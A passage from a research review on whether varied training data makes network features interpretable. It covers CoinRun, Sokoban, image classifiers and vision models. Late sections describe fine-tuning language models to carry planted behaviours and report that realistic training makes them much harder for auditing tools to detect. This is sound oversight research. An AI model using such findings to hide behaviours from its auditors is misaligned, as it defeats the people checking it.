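This kind of noise is much too small to explain the overall rise. All twelve ratings of networks trained on 1,000 levels or fewer are lower than any of the twelve ratings of networks trained on 10,000 or more.

Bias is a bigger worry than noise, and the researchers identify two sources of it. The raters weren't fully blind, because the smoothness of the value function reveals roughly how many levels a network has memorised. They also found the rating tedious and stopped once they thought the trend was clear, which favours whatever trend was visible at that point. The researchers describe the results as mainly illustrative.

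The scoring criterion is also a problem, because a feature lost marks if it made the value depend on background objects. Suppose a network has memorised a level and uses a certain background object to tell that forty steps remain. A person could fully understand what that feature responds to and what it does, and it would still score badly. The ratings therefore partly measure whether the network plays for sensible reasons, which builds a link to generalisation into the criterion itself.

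Even so, generalisation improved first, and most of the gain in interpretability came later. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, the failure rate on unseen levels fell from 37% to 26%, while the share of interpretable features stayed flat or fell. At 3,000 levels the agents completed 90% of unseen levels, but the raters could make sense of only about a third of the features. Perhaps the early progress came from crude habits that work in most levels, such as jumping often while running right, and only the harder levels require reliable object detectors. This explanation fits the later results, in which the failure rate fell from 26% to 1.2% between 1,000 and 30,000 levels as the features became interpretable.

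The finding about generalisation has also held in other games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of sixteen generated games, including a slightly different CoinRun. Agents overfitted to small sets of levels in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to do about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In a further test, agents always played the levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several levels, but when Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

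That work measured scores and didn't examine the networks' features. No one appears to have published a replication of the interpretability ratings, in CoinRun or any other game. A replication wouldn't be especially hard, since Hilton and colleagues released the networks they rated, along with others trained on all sixteen games.

### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

Ratings depend on judgement, but a prediction about what happens when someone edits the network can simply be wrong. Hilton and colleagues therefore tried to remove the agent's ability to detect one kind of obstacle. If v is the direction for buzzsaws, the matrix

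P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

leaves everything in the layer's activations unchanged except the component along v, which it deletes. The team multiplied the next layer's weights by P, so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw signal. Because v was close to a single channel, this nearly amounts to cutting that channel's outgoing connections. They then had each version of the agent play 10,000 levels.

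| Version | Killed by buzzsaw | Killed by enemy moving left | Killed by enemy moving right | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

After the first edit, deaths from buzzsaws became more than thirty times as common, and the agent was no worse at anything else. The second edit was almost as specific. Besides deaths from enemies moving left, it raised deaths from enemies moving right, but enemies can turn round, so some of those had probably been moving left when the agent should have reacted. These results are stronger evidence than the ratings that the researchers understood the two directions, because a wrong label would be very unlikely to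 lead to such specific damage.

When the buzzsaws were invisible, the agent died on them in 32.20% of levels (last row). Removing the direction produced only about 39% of the effect of making them invisible. Repeating the edit raised this to about 50%, but going further began to harm other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. One candidate is the "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" direction, which would explain the harm to other abilities, since the agent also needs to see platforms.

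Training on many varied levels gave the network an interpretable buzzsaw detector. The label on the buzzsaw direction was correct, but the direction was not the network's only buzzsaw detector, and most of what keeps the agent alive does not depend on it.

### When synthetic images show nothing

Researchers often study an image classifier's units by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels, step by step, to make a chosen unit fire as strongly as possible. This produces recognisable textures and objects on networks trained on ImageNet, but on the CoinRun network it produced featureless clouds of colour in every layer except the first. Hilton and colleagues tried shifting the image between steps, penalising extreme colours and optimising for other targets, but none of these changes helped.

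They also tried more diverse training data, retraining the network on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork and, separately, adding noise to the images. Neither change improved the synthetic images. They think this is because small configurations of pixels are enough to identify objects in CoinRun, even with the new artwork. A detector that relies on these configurations works on game images but behaves unpredictably on the strange images that the optimisation passes through. The attributions also support this explanation, since in one example just ten combinations of position and direction accounted for over 80% of the total.

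This failure led the researchers to make two qualifications. They think diversity may have to be judged against the task. They also note that a lack of variety in low-level patterns seemed to spoil the synthetic images at every level of abstraction, not just the lowest, possibly because the method has to work backwards through the early layers to reach the pixels.

This failure may come from one method of displaying the features rather than from the network. The team could interpret the object detectors in the third layer when they looked at real game images, so the features were there.

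### Networks that predict CoinRun's reward

In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) studied a simpler task in the same game and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. His networks received two consecutive images from a game played by another agent and had to predict the reward, which was 10 when the character reached the coin and 0 otherwise. He trained them on about 900,000 such pairs, of which just under 1% showed the character reaching the coin. Always guessing the average reward would give a squared error of 0.92. His two main networks had errors of 0.046 and 0.038 on new examples.

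Filan tested whether the networks represent the distance between the character and the coin, since the task seems to require representing where one is in relation to the other. He used linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations fitted to predict some quantity. The best probes had about two thirds of the error of guessing the average distance, or about half when he used only images with the coin in view. Networks that remove 95% of the error in predicting reward evidently do so without representing a precise distance, or at least one that a linear probe can read.

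The networks' predictions were stranger on unusual inputs. For images of random pixels, one network predicted an average reward of between 7 and 10 and the other between 40 and 70, although the maximum in the game is 10. Filan also edited sixteen real successes so that the character jumped up to a coin above it. The networks' predictions fell from 9.7 for the originals to 0.15 and 0.3 for the edited versions.

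He concludes that standard interpretability tools wrongly assume that networks represent comprehensible features as directions, and that the field needs another way of thinking. That goes further than his evidence. In a control experiment, he trained networks to report the average distance between dots of the same colour, a task that depends only on distance, and his probes still only halved the error, perhaps partly because those networks were less accurate. A probe's poor performance is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the feature. The experiment with edited coins provides stronger evidence, but it rules out only the particular feature he expected.

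Filan's result is weak evidence against the diversity hypothesis. CoinRun varies the layout of its levels, but the coin is always at the end, so successes look much the same across levels. This is also why some agents run past a coin that someone has moved. A network could predict the reward from a few typical arrangements of character, coin and ground, and training would not penalise it for this. If the hypothesis is about diversity in the successes as well as the levels, it predicts Filan's result, but he didn't vary the number of levels, so this reading remains untested.

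### Robot arms in changing colours

Visual variety did make a difference in a task that depended on it more. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained networks to move two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, to a red ball. Some agents always saw the same scene. For others, the colours and textures of everything except the ball changed at every step, a technique called domain randomisation that helps robots cope with the real world. The researchers directly compared narrow and diverse training data, using the same architecture and five networks per condition.

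Here synthetic images did show that many second-layer units in the Fetch agents trained on a fixed scene simply responded to red. With randomised scenes, units in that layer responded to something like the ball, a red patch with blue-green around it. The agents' behaviour was consistent with this. When a red cube appeared beside the ball, Fetch agents that had trained on the fixed scene and could also sense their own joints reached the ball only 24% of the time, compared with 96% for those trained on randomised scenes. For Jaco the figures were 26% and 97%.

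The benefit was limited to the early layers. Images optimised for the value and policy outputs were largely uninterpretable under both kinds of training. That fits the idea that diversity acts level by level, because only the low-level appearance of the scene varied and the task stayed the same. The early layers didn't benefit in every case. One Jaco network trained with randomised scenes had several first-layer units that looked dead, and second-layer units with no particular pattern. Removing a unit whose synthetic image was almost black lowered the network's success rate from 81% to 72%, so the unit had a function that its image didn't show. The Jaco agents trained without randomisation also had fairly structured units, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the harder task. Nobody rated these units blind, and the images come from the best network in each condition.

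A network trained on varied data can also learn separate features for separate cases instead of features that the cases share. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent trained on a mixture of very dark and very light backgrounds. When the researchers plotted its internal activity for the same game situations with different backgrounds, the activity for dark and light backgrounds formed clearly separate clusters. An agent trained with an added regularisation term represented both groups in much the same way. This is only a mild example, because two groups of backgrounds are few enough for a network to handle one by one.

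### Reading a Sokoban agent's plans

The most thorough account of a game-playing network so far concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of an agent's three recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next. They could label 75 of the channels (78%) and found no pattern in the other 21. Because they inspected every channel, the 78% isn't inflated by selecting channels that were easy to label.

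Most of the labelled channels represent the agent's plans. Each channel is a grid laid over the board, and activity at a square in a "right" channel means that the agent will later push a box on that square to the right. Planned moves aren't visible in the input, but the channels were easy to interpret once someone compared them with the agent's future moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the labels by changing activations to make the agent take a different move. This worked 86% of the time with the channels for box movements but only 53% with those for the agent's own movements, which have an effect only when it isn't pushing a box. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels, which include all the unlabelled ones, cut it by about 10%. The drop was smaller partly because there are fewer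 of these channels, but erasing 37 path channels at random still cut the share by 41%. The unlabelled channels therefore seem to matter less for long plans, though they do have some effect.

The researchers also examined the weights between channels and found that these extend a plan square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 let an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 board. A simpler, automatic version of the analysis found the same kinds of channels and weights in four more networks.

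It is unclear whether this supports the diversity hypothesis. Sokoban has even fewer visual patterns than CoinRun, and its rules are at least as simple. Simple rules were supposed to explain why the higher-level features were unreadable in CoinRun, but in Sokoban the plans are the most readable part of the network. The training data may still be diverse at the level of plans, because different puzzles need different routes. But nobody specified the levels of abstraction in advance, and a hypothesis that lets people choose them afterwards can fit either result. The architecture may also explain much of the readability, since it gives every channel a grid that lines up with the board. Training the same network on a hundred puzzles and labelling its channels again would help to separate these explanations, but Taufeeque and colleagues didn't vary the training puzzles.

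## Experiments that change the training data of image and language models

Researchers rarely train a second image or language model on different data to see whether its parts become easier to understand. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that most work on circuits examines a single model, often at a single point in its training. A few studies compare networks trained on different data, but they usually change something else too, such as the task, the labels or the stage of training when the data is introduced.

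### Matching units to labelled concepts

*Network Dissection* (2017) is the largest comparison of this kind in image models. Bau, Zhou and colleagues used a program instead of human raters, so they could score every unit in many networks. Their test images are labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes.

For each unit k, the program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the test images. The positions above that level form the unit's mask, M. If L is the area labelled with some concept, the unit's score for that concept is

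IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

or the area where mask and label overlap, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. A unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.

The 0.04 threshold is low. Suppose dogs cover 2% of all pixels. A mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels and lies entirely on dogs scores 0.25, but it would reach 0.04 with only about a fifth of its area on dogs. A randomly placed mask would have about 2% of its area on dogs, so a unit that just reaches the threshold clearly has something to do with dogs, but most of its strongest activity could still be on other things. Bau and colleagues report that moving the threshold changes the counts but not the ranking of the networks.

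The program can also miss readable units, because it can only assign concepts from its list. Human raters accepted 71% of its labels for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older classifier with five such layers, and 37% for the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of human-written labels for those layers, respectively. The counts are therefore more trustworthy for late layers, where most of the comparisons took place.

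### Scenes, objects and no labels

ImageNet labels each of its 1.2 million photographs with one of 1,000 object names. The Places dataset labels photographs by type of scene, such as kitchen or coast. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted the object detectors in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and of ResNet, a much deeper network.

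| Network | Training data | Units that detect an object | Different objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

Training on scenes nearly doubled the number of different objects that AlexNet's units detect. In ResNet, it raised that number by only 12%, and the total number of object detectors fell. Changing the architecture had a larger effect than changing the data. Among networks trained on ImageNet, the number of different objects rose from 21 in AlexNet to 75 in ResNet, although ResNet's last layer also has eight times as many units.

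Bau and colleagues explain the advantage of Places by noting that a scene contains several objects, so detectors for many objects help to recognise it. The method's list of concepts may also explain some of the advantage. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and dog detectors are the most common detectors in the networks trained on it. A unit for spaniels and a unit for terriers would both count as "dog", so the method can't measure variety among breeds, where ImageNet is most detailed.

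It isn't clear whether ImageNet or Places is more diverse, since ImageNet has more categories and Places has busier pictures. Two other comparisons are easier to interpret. Places comes in one version with 205 types of scene and 2.4 million images, and another with 365 types and 1.6 million images. If variety matters more than quantity, the second should produce more detectors. *Network Dissection* ranks networks by the number of different concepts their units detect, and the version with 365 types ranks higher for the classifiers AlexNet and GoogLeNet but lower for a third, VGG. The paper also ranks an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and Places together. This network had the most varied data but ranked below the AlexNet trained on the 365 scene types alone. Perhaps 256 units were too few for both collections, but the result doesn't fit the expectation that more variety makes units more readable.

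Labels made a much bigger difference. Bau and colleagues examined ten networks with AlexNet's design or a close relative of it that had learned from unlabelled images or video, for instance by colouring in grey photographs, solving jigsaw puzzles or predicting which sounds go with a picture. These networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues write that none of them approached the networks trained with labels. An untrained AlexNet with random weights came last. Some of the ten, including the colouring network, had trained on ImageNet's photographs without the labels, so varied photographs aren't enough by themselves, and the training task also has to make object detectors useful. The colouring network also had almost no units for colour, which it never received as input.

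A network can still develop object units without any labels if its task requires them. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a generator, a network that learns to turn random numbers into realistic pictures, in this case of kitchens. One of its middle layers had 19 units that matched objects, such as ovens and chairs, and 41 that matched parts of objects. The training pictures all showed kitchens, but the contents of the kitchens varied. The diversity hypothesis predicts object units under these conditions if it applies separately to scenes and objects, though nobody trained a second generator on kitchens that all looked alike for comparison.

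Comparing a network before and after retraining on new data avoids some of the differences between separately trained networks. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a dataset of objects, and continued its training on Places, a dataset of scenes. They did the reverse with another AlexNet. The number of different objects detected fell and then rose in the network retrained on Places, and slowly declined in the one retrained on ImageNet. In each case, a little over half of the 256 units kept their concept. Many of the others switched to a concept that looked similar. For example, a detector for white dogs became a detector for waterfalls. The data and labels together seem to affect how many objects the units detect, even when the architecture and starting weights stay the same.

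Training techniques, as well as data, affected the detectors. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity during training, the number of detectors fell sharply and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Without dropout, the network had fewer object detectors and more texture detectors. This is some evidence against the argument that dropout blurs individual units, although AlexNet applies dropout only in later layers.

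They also rotated AlexNet's last convolutional layer at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer carries the same information, and the rest of the network can undo the rotation and give the same answers, but the rotated units detected 80% fewer different concepts. Two networks could therefore represent the same features and get very different scores, because the features line up with individual units in only one of them. A low count after a change of training data might mean only that the features line up less well with the units.

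One result in the 2020 paper more directly supports the link between general features and readable ones. Bau and colleagues measured how much a VGG classifier's accuracy on each type of scene fell when they switched off each unit in its last convolutional layer. Units that were important for many types of scene matched a concept better than units that were important for one or none. These units all belong to one network trained on one data set, so differences between data sets can't explain the result.

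### Scrambled labels

A network can't learn a general rule if there isn't one in its data. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) kept the training images the same but randomly moved a chosen share of their labels to other images. A network has to memorise those labels to get them right. They did this with three kinds of network, from a small one that reads handwritten digits to a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet.

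They then switched off more and more units, in random order, and measured accuracy on the training images. Networks that had memorised scrambled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. The researchers suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so any given unit is more likely to hold something the network needs. Among 200 networks with the same architecture and the same true labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood the loss of units better than the five that did worst.

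This shows how much a network depends on its units, not how hard they are to understand. Morcos and colleagues did measure one property that is closer to readability, class selectivity, which compares a unit's average activity for its favourite class, μ_max, with its average for all the others, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. In networks trained on true labels, selective units were no more important than the rest. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 in the digit network. It was −0.428 in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, so removing the more selective units there tended to do less damage.

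A class is only one kind of concept, so this need not be a warning against studying readable units at all, though some readers take it as one. A wheel detector that fires for cars, lorries and bicycles would have low selectivity for any one class, yet it is the kind of general, readable feature that the diversity hypothesis is about. Morcos and colleagues say they didn't examine selectivity for features. Their results agree with Network Dissection that batch normalisation lowers the selectivity of units while increasing the information each unit carries about the classes overall.

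Scrambling labels removes the connection between photographs and their labels but leaves the photographs as varied as before. The experiment tests what happens when a network memorises, which is one step in the argument for the hypothesis, but it provides little evidence about the effects of varied data.

### One picture, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, kept the data identical and changed how the network came to fit it. Each of their networks draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on every position produces the whole picture. Recording one hidden unit at every position produces a picture of that unit's response to every possible input, so researchers don't have to guess what the unit does from a few inputs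 that activate it strongly.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the site bred slightly altered versions of the networks that drew them. Over many rounds, abstract shapes turned into a skull or a butterfly. Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks to draw the same pictures with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the error. These networks drew almost identical pictures, but their units responded differently. Most units in the Picbreeder butterfly network show simple, symmetrical patterns that follow the shape of the wings, while those in the network trained by gradient descent show asymmetrical patterns full of fine detail.

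Kumar and colleagues call the second kind a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent affect one another. In an image generator, for example, changing the colour of someone's hair might also change the leaves in the background. The opposite is a unified factored representation, with one mechanism for each concept and no interference between mechanisms. The researchers suspect that large language models have fractured entangled representations too, but their evidence comes from networks that each draw one small picture.

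The result is mixed evidence for the diversity hypothesis. Ordinary training on a single picture, which is about as narrow as training data can be, produced units that are hard to read, as the hypothesis predicts. But the Picbreeder networks draw the same picture with readable units, so narrow data doesn't have to lead to unreadable parts. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the Picbreeder networks were shaped by varied goals. Each one descends from a long line of networks that drew other pictures, and in every generation people selected the pictures they liked. A mechanism for symmetry that survives many changes of subject has been useful for more than one picture, whereas the network trained by gradient descent only ever had one target. On this reading, variety matters, but it can come from a sequence of goals as well as from a data set.

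A reply from some of the same researchers casts doubt on the need for that history. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a network by gradient descent to draw the butterfly while a second network, an autoencoder, tried to compress the pattern of each unit. In one version, it had to squeeze a unit's values at all 65,536 pixels into two numbers and then rebuild them. The drawing network minimised

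total loss = drawing error + λ × rebuilding error

where λ sets how much the compression counts. To lower the total, the network had to make its units' patterns regular enough to compress. The autoencoder learned only from the quarter of the pixels that it already rebuilt best for each unit. Otherwise it would have adapted to the messy patterns, and the pressure to tidy them up would have disappeared.

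The resulting units look much more regular, even though the training data is the same picture and no evolution is involved. This is expected, since the training rewards regularity directly and the researchers judged the improvement by eye after tuning the settings by trial and error. Regular patterns also aren't always meaningful. Other replies that Sheppard and colleagues cite examine smoothing the units' patterns, or relate their quality to the network's depth and sparsity, which are also causes other than data.

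Their other experiment gives a better reason to care about regularity. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic that uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96. Such a network first memorises the examples and much later suddenly starts to solve problems it hasn't seen, which researchers call grokking. In one ordinary run, the network got the training examples right within 1,000 steps but solved new problems only after about 79,000. The units' patterns gradually became regular as the network approached this point. With the fastest version of the compression method, a typical network reached it in about a twelfth of the steps. The training examples stayed the same throughout, so their diversity can't explain why the units became more regular. The regularity seems to depend on whatever makes a network switch from memorising to a general rule, and varied data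 is only one possible cause of that switch.

### How many tasks a transformer needs

In most of these studies, nobody can say how much more diverse one data set is than another. Raventós and colleagues, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), measured diversity as the number of different tasks, M, in the training data. They chose M and kept the total number of sequences at 128 million. Each sequence consisted of paired inputs and outputs, (x, y), where y = w·x plus noise. The list of numbers w defines the task and stays the same within a sequence. The transformers they trained never received w, so they had to work out from the earlier pairs how to predict the next y.

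There are two natural ways to solve this problem. A model can store the M training tasks, check how well each one fits the pairs so far, and average them accordingly:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the best possible method if every future task comes from the stored list. The alternative is ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates w from the pairs alone:

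ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X and y contain all the pairs so far. It doesn't need a list.

Suppose w is a single number, the training tasks are w = 1 and w = 3, and σ² is 0.25. A sequence from a new task, w = 5, begins with x = 1 and y = 5. The prediction from w = 3 is off by 2 and the prediction from w = 1 is off by 4, so the first method gives almost all the weight to w = 3, and its estimate stays near 3 however many more pairs arrive. Ridge regression estimates 5/1.25 = 4 after one such pair and 50/10.25, or about 4.9, after ten.

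With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's errors closely followed those of the first method, and it couldn't solve new tasks. With enough tasks, it behaved like ridge regression and could solve new ones. In a smaller version of the model, the change came at around 2,900 tasks. Above that, the model learned much as it would have with unlimited new tasks, and training for four times as long made little difference. This is the clearest evidence so far that the variety of data, rather than the amount, can move a network from a solution tied to its examples to a general one. However, the model also had less practice on each task as the number of tasks rose, from two million sequences per task with 64 tasks to about 44,000 with 2,900.

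As a formula, the memorising solution is hardly more difficult to understand than ridge regression, the general solution. Both fit on one line, and the memorising solution may be easier to explain to someone who knows no algebra, because it compares the examples with a list of known cases and uses the ones that fit. But a full description of it must include the list. If each task consists of eight numbers, the list contains 512 numbers for 64 tasks and about 23,000 for 2,900 tasks. Ridge regression needs none of these numbers, so it is much simpler by this measure.

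More varied tasks could give a network a better solution with less readable parts. In a network that stores tasks, one direction might track how well task 17 fits the examples so far. A person could describe that direction completely, even though task 17 means nothing outside this data set. A network that carries out ridge regression has to do the work of inverting a matrix over several layers, and its activations may hold half-finished estimates that make sense only to someone who knows the algorithm. This experiment doesn't show whether the parts are harder to read, because it compared the model's predictions with the two formulas and didn't look at units or directions.

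As with the CoinRun ratings, the result depends on the definition of interpretable. A part that tracks a memorised task can count as interpretable if a person only has to be able to describe it, but not if it also has to work for sensible reasons.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Large language models are too expensive to train from scratch repeatedly on different data, so researchers usually fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further. To test their tools, they often plant an unusual behaviour in a model by fine-tuning it, then check whether the tools can find that behaviour. A model with a planted behaviour is called a model organism.

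Narrow fine-tuning, where all the new data concerns one behaviour, leaves easily detected traces in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) compared the activations of narrowly fine-tuned models with those of the original models. Adding a multiple of the average difference to the activations while the fine-tuned model writes exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning changed, and the resulting text often revealed the planted behaviour.

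This result may be compatible with the diversity hypothesis, even though the hypothesis seems to predict that such narrow data would produce something hard to read. The model had already learned from an enormous variety of text before the fine-tuning. If it already had a direction for submarines, for example, training it to talk about submarines may have done little more than strengthen that direction. The trace would then be readable because of the earlier, diverse data.

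When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, their methods worked less well. Even one unrelated example for every ten about the behaviour reliably weakened the results. The methods might therefore have been detecting the narrowness of the training as much as the behaviour. If so, their success on narrowly trained models is little evidence that they would work on models that develop unwanted behaviour in ordinary training.

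### One behaviour, seven training methods

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this worry on 61 models with about a billion weights each. They used seven training methods to plant each of three harmless behaviours: treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines in military contexts.

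Six of these methods add the behaviour to a finished model by training it on example conversations, on documents that mention the behaviour indirectly, or on pairs of answers, one of which the model learns to prefer. Each kind of data is used either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method is more realistic because it approximates how a model might pick up the behaviour during normal development. The developers of OLMo, one of the two base models, published all its training data, so Szablewski and colleagues could alter part of the original preference data and run that stage of training again.

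A model that shows its behaviour more often might be easier to catch for that reason alone, so the researchers adjusted the training until the seven versions showed each behaviour about equally often when the subject came up. Nearly all were within six percentage points of the realistic version. The researchers also left out the submarine models trained on documents, because an outsider could guess the behaviour from their ordinary answers.

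They then tried to find the behaviours with four tools. These were Minder and colleagues' steering method, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), and the logit lens and Jacobian lens, which translate activations into the words they make more likely. With the steering method and the oracle, every behaviour was hardest or second hardest to find in the realistic version, for both base models. The same was true of the logit lens, with one exception in the models that prefer Italian food. The oracle's answers revealed the right behaviour in 10.8% of cases for the realistic models, compared with 41.1% for all the trained models.

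This result would be surprising if realistic data made networks easier to understand, but superposition is a plausible explanation. In the realistic version, the behaviour is a small part of a large and varied data set, and toy models of superposition predict that rare features will share dimensions with other features.

However, there are several reasons not to count this result against the diversity hypothesis. Besides having more varied data, the realistic models acquired the behaviour at a different stage, and the researchers produced the altered data in a different way for each behaviour. The way they produced it affected the submarine models. When they generated new training data with a language model instead of taking it from existing sources, the behaviour became harder to find, although it was just as frequent. The order of the training data made little difference in the one family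 of models where they varied it.

Szablewski and colleagues also have versions with and without unrelated data, so they can partly separate the effect of variety from other effects. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, adding unrelated data made the behaviour clearly harder to find in two cases, clearly easier in two, and made no real difference in four. This disagrees with Minder and colleagues' earlier finding, even though the share of unrelated data was much larger. Variety alone apparently doesn't reliably make a behaviour harder or easier to find.

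Another experiment suggests that the tools partly detect the odd style of the training data. The researchers had each model write answers and trained a fresh copy of the other base model on them. These students showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, but the oracle's success rate was only 16.3%. For students of models trained on preference pairs after the fact, it was 6.0%, even lower than for the realistic models. The students had learned from ordinary answers with the behaviour scattered among them, and had never seen the peculiar documents and conversations used to train their teachers. The tools' success in reading the behaviour in the teachers may therefore have been largely due to unnatural training data.

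The more basic problem is that finding a behaviour differs from understanding a part. All four tools are for finding what is unusual about a model, and in the main experiments three of them worked on differences between the model and its ancestor, as did the oracle. After narrow fine-tuning, that difference contains hardly anything except the planted behaviour. After a whole stage of normal training, it probably includes hundreds of other changes, and a small preference for Italian food is easy to overlook among them. Each of those changes could still be clear to someone who looked at it separately. Conversely, a tool could reveal that a model is obsessed with submarines without anyone knowing which parts are responsible or how they work.

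All 61 models had also gone through the same kind of broad training on text before the experiment began. The study varied only a small final stage of training, while the diversity hypothesis concerns whether the network forms clear features in the first place. Testing that hypothesis in language models would require training them from the start on narrower and broader collections of text, then comparing their parts. Szablewski and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders, which come closest to local analysis, but found too little valid signal to include them in the main results.

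## Tests of whether people can understand units in vision models

Some researchers have tested units on hundreds of strangers instead of relying on a pair of raters or a program. They use methods from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli. A participant sees examples of what excites a unit and then predicts how it will respond to something new. The prediction is either right or wrong, so nobody has to judge whether the unit makes sense.

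### Choosing between two images

Judy Borowski and colleagues designed the standard test. The right side of a screen shows nine images that excite a unit very strongly, and the left side shows nine that excite it very weakly. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one of each kind, and the participant picks the one that goes better with the images on the right. Someone who guesses will be right half the time.

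Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used this test to compare nine models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. For each unit, they ranked ImageNet's about 1.3 million training photographs by how strongly each one excited the unit. They planned twenty trials per unit, so they set aside the top 180 photographs as examples and the next twenty as test images. Each trial's nine examples came from nine different bands of the top 180, which kept the trials about equally informative. They chose the weak photographs in the same way from the bottom of the ranking.

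This test is easy because every photograph comes from the top or bottom 0.02% of the ranking. People can pass it even when the unit is polysemantic. Suppose five of the nine strong examples show cat faces and four show the fronts of cars. A participant who sees a car among the test images will correctly pick it without knowing why cats and cars belong together.

### From one million photographs to 400 million

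Zimmermann and colleagues tested 767 units, choosing each by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. Thirty people judged each unit. In total, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, and the analysis used the 76,000 that passed attention checks.

The oldest model was GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, and the largest had thirteen times as many weights. In two comparisons relevant to training data, the team tested two versions each of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. One version of each had learned to classify about a million ImageNet photographs. The other had learned to match 400 million images with their captions, a method called CLIP.

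People chose correctly about 80% of the time when the examples were real photographs, with little difference between models. Training on 400 million images did not make units easier to understand, and no newer model was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. Units were also no clearer in models that classified ImageNet more accurately or made more human-like decisions. Synthetic images helped less than real photographs in every model the team tested them on.

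The team chose the number of units so that the study could detect a gap of ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. The extra images could have made units a few points clearer without the study detecting it, but a change as large as the one in CoinRun would almost certainly have shown up.

Training may have affected which layers contain the clear units. In both CLIP models, later layers tended to score higher than early ones. The rank correlation between a layer's position and its score was 0.64 for the CLIP ViT and 0.39 for the CLIP ResNet, compared with 0.26 and 0.16 for the same designs trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large data sets might make later layers clearer and early ones less clear.

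The gain in later layers fits the diversity hypothesis, since captioned web images probably vary much more than ImageNet in their scenes and events, but hardly more in their edges and textures. However, the hypothesis doesn't predict the loss in early layers. The captions alone could also explain the gain, because training on them rewards a network for representing whatever people describe.

### Slightly weaker images

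For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, the team repeated the test with the same examples but less extreme test images. The strongly activating test image now came from the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than 99% of photographs did. Accuracy fell sharply for both models, and fell further with test images from the 95th and 85th percentiles. With synthetic examples, people did little better than chance.

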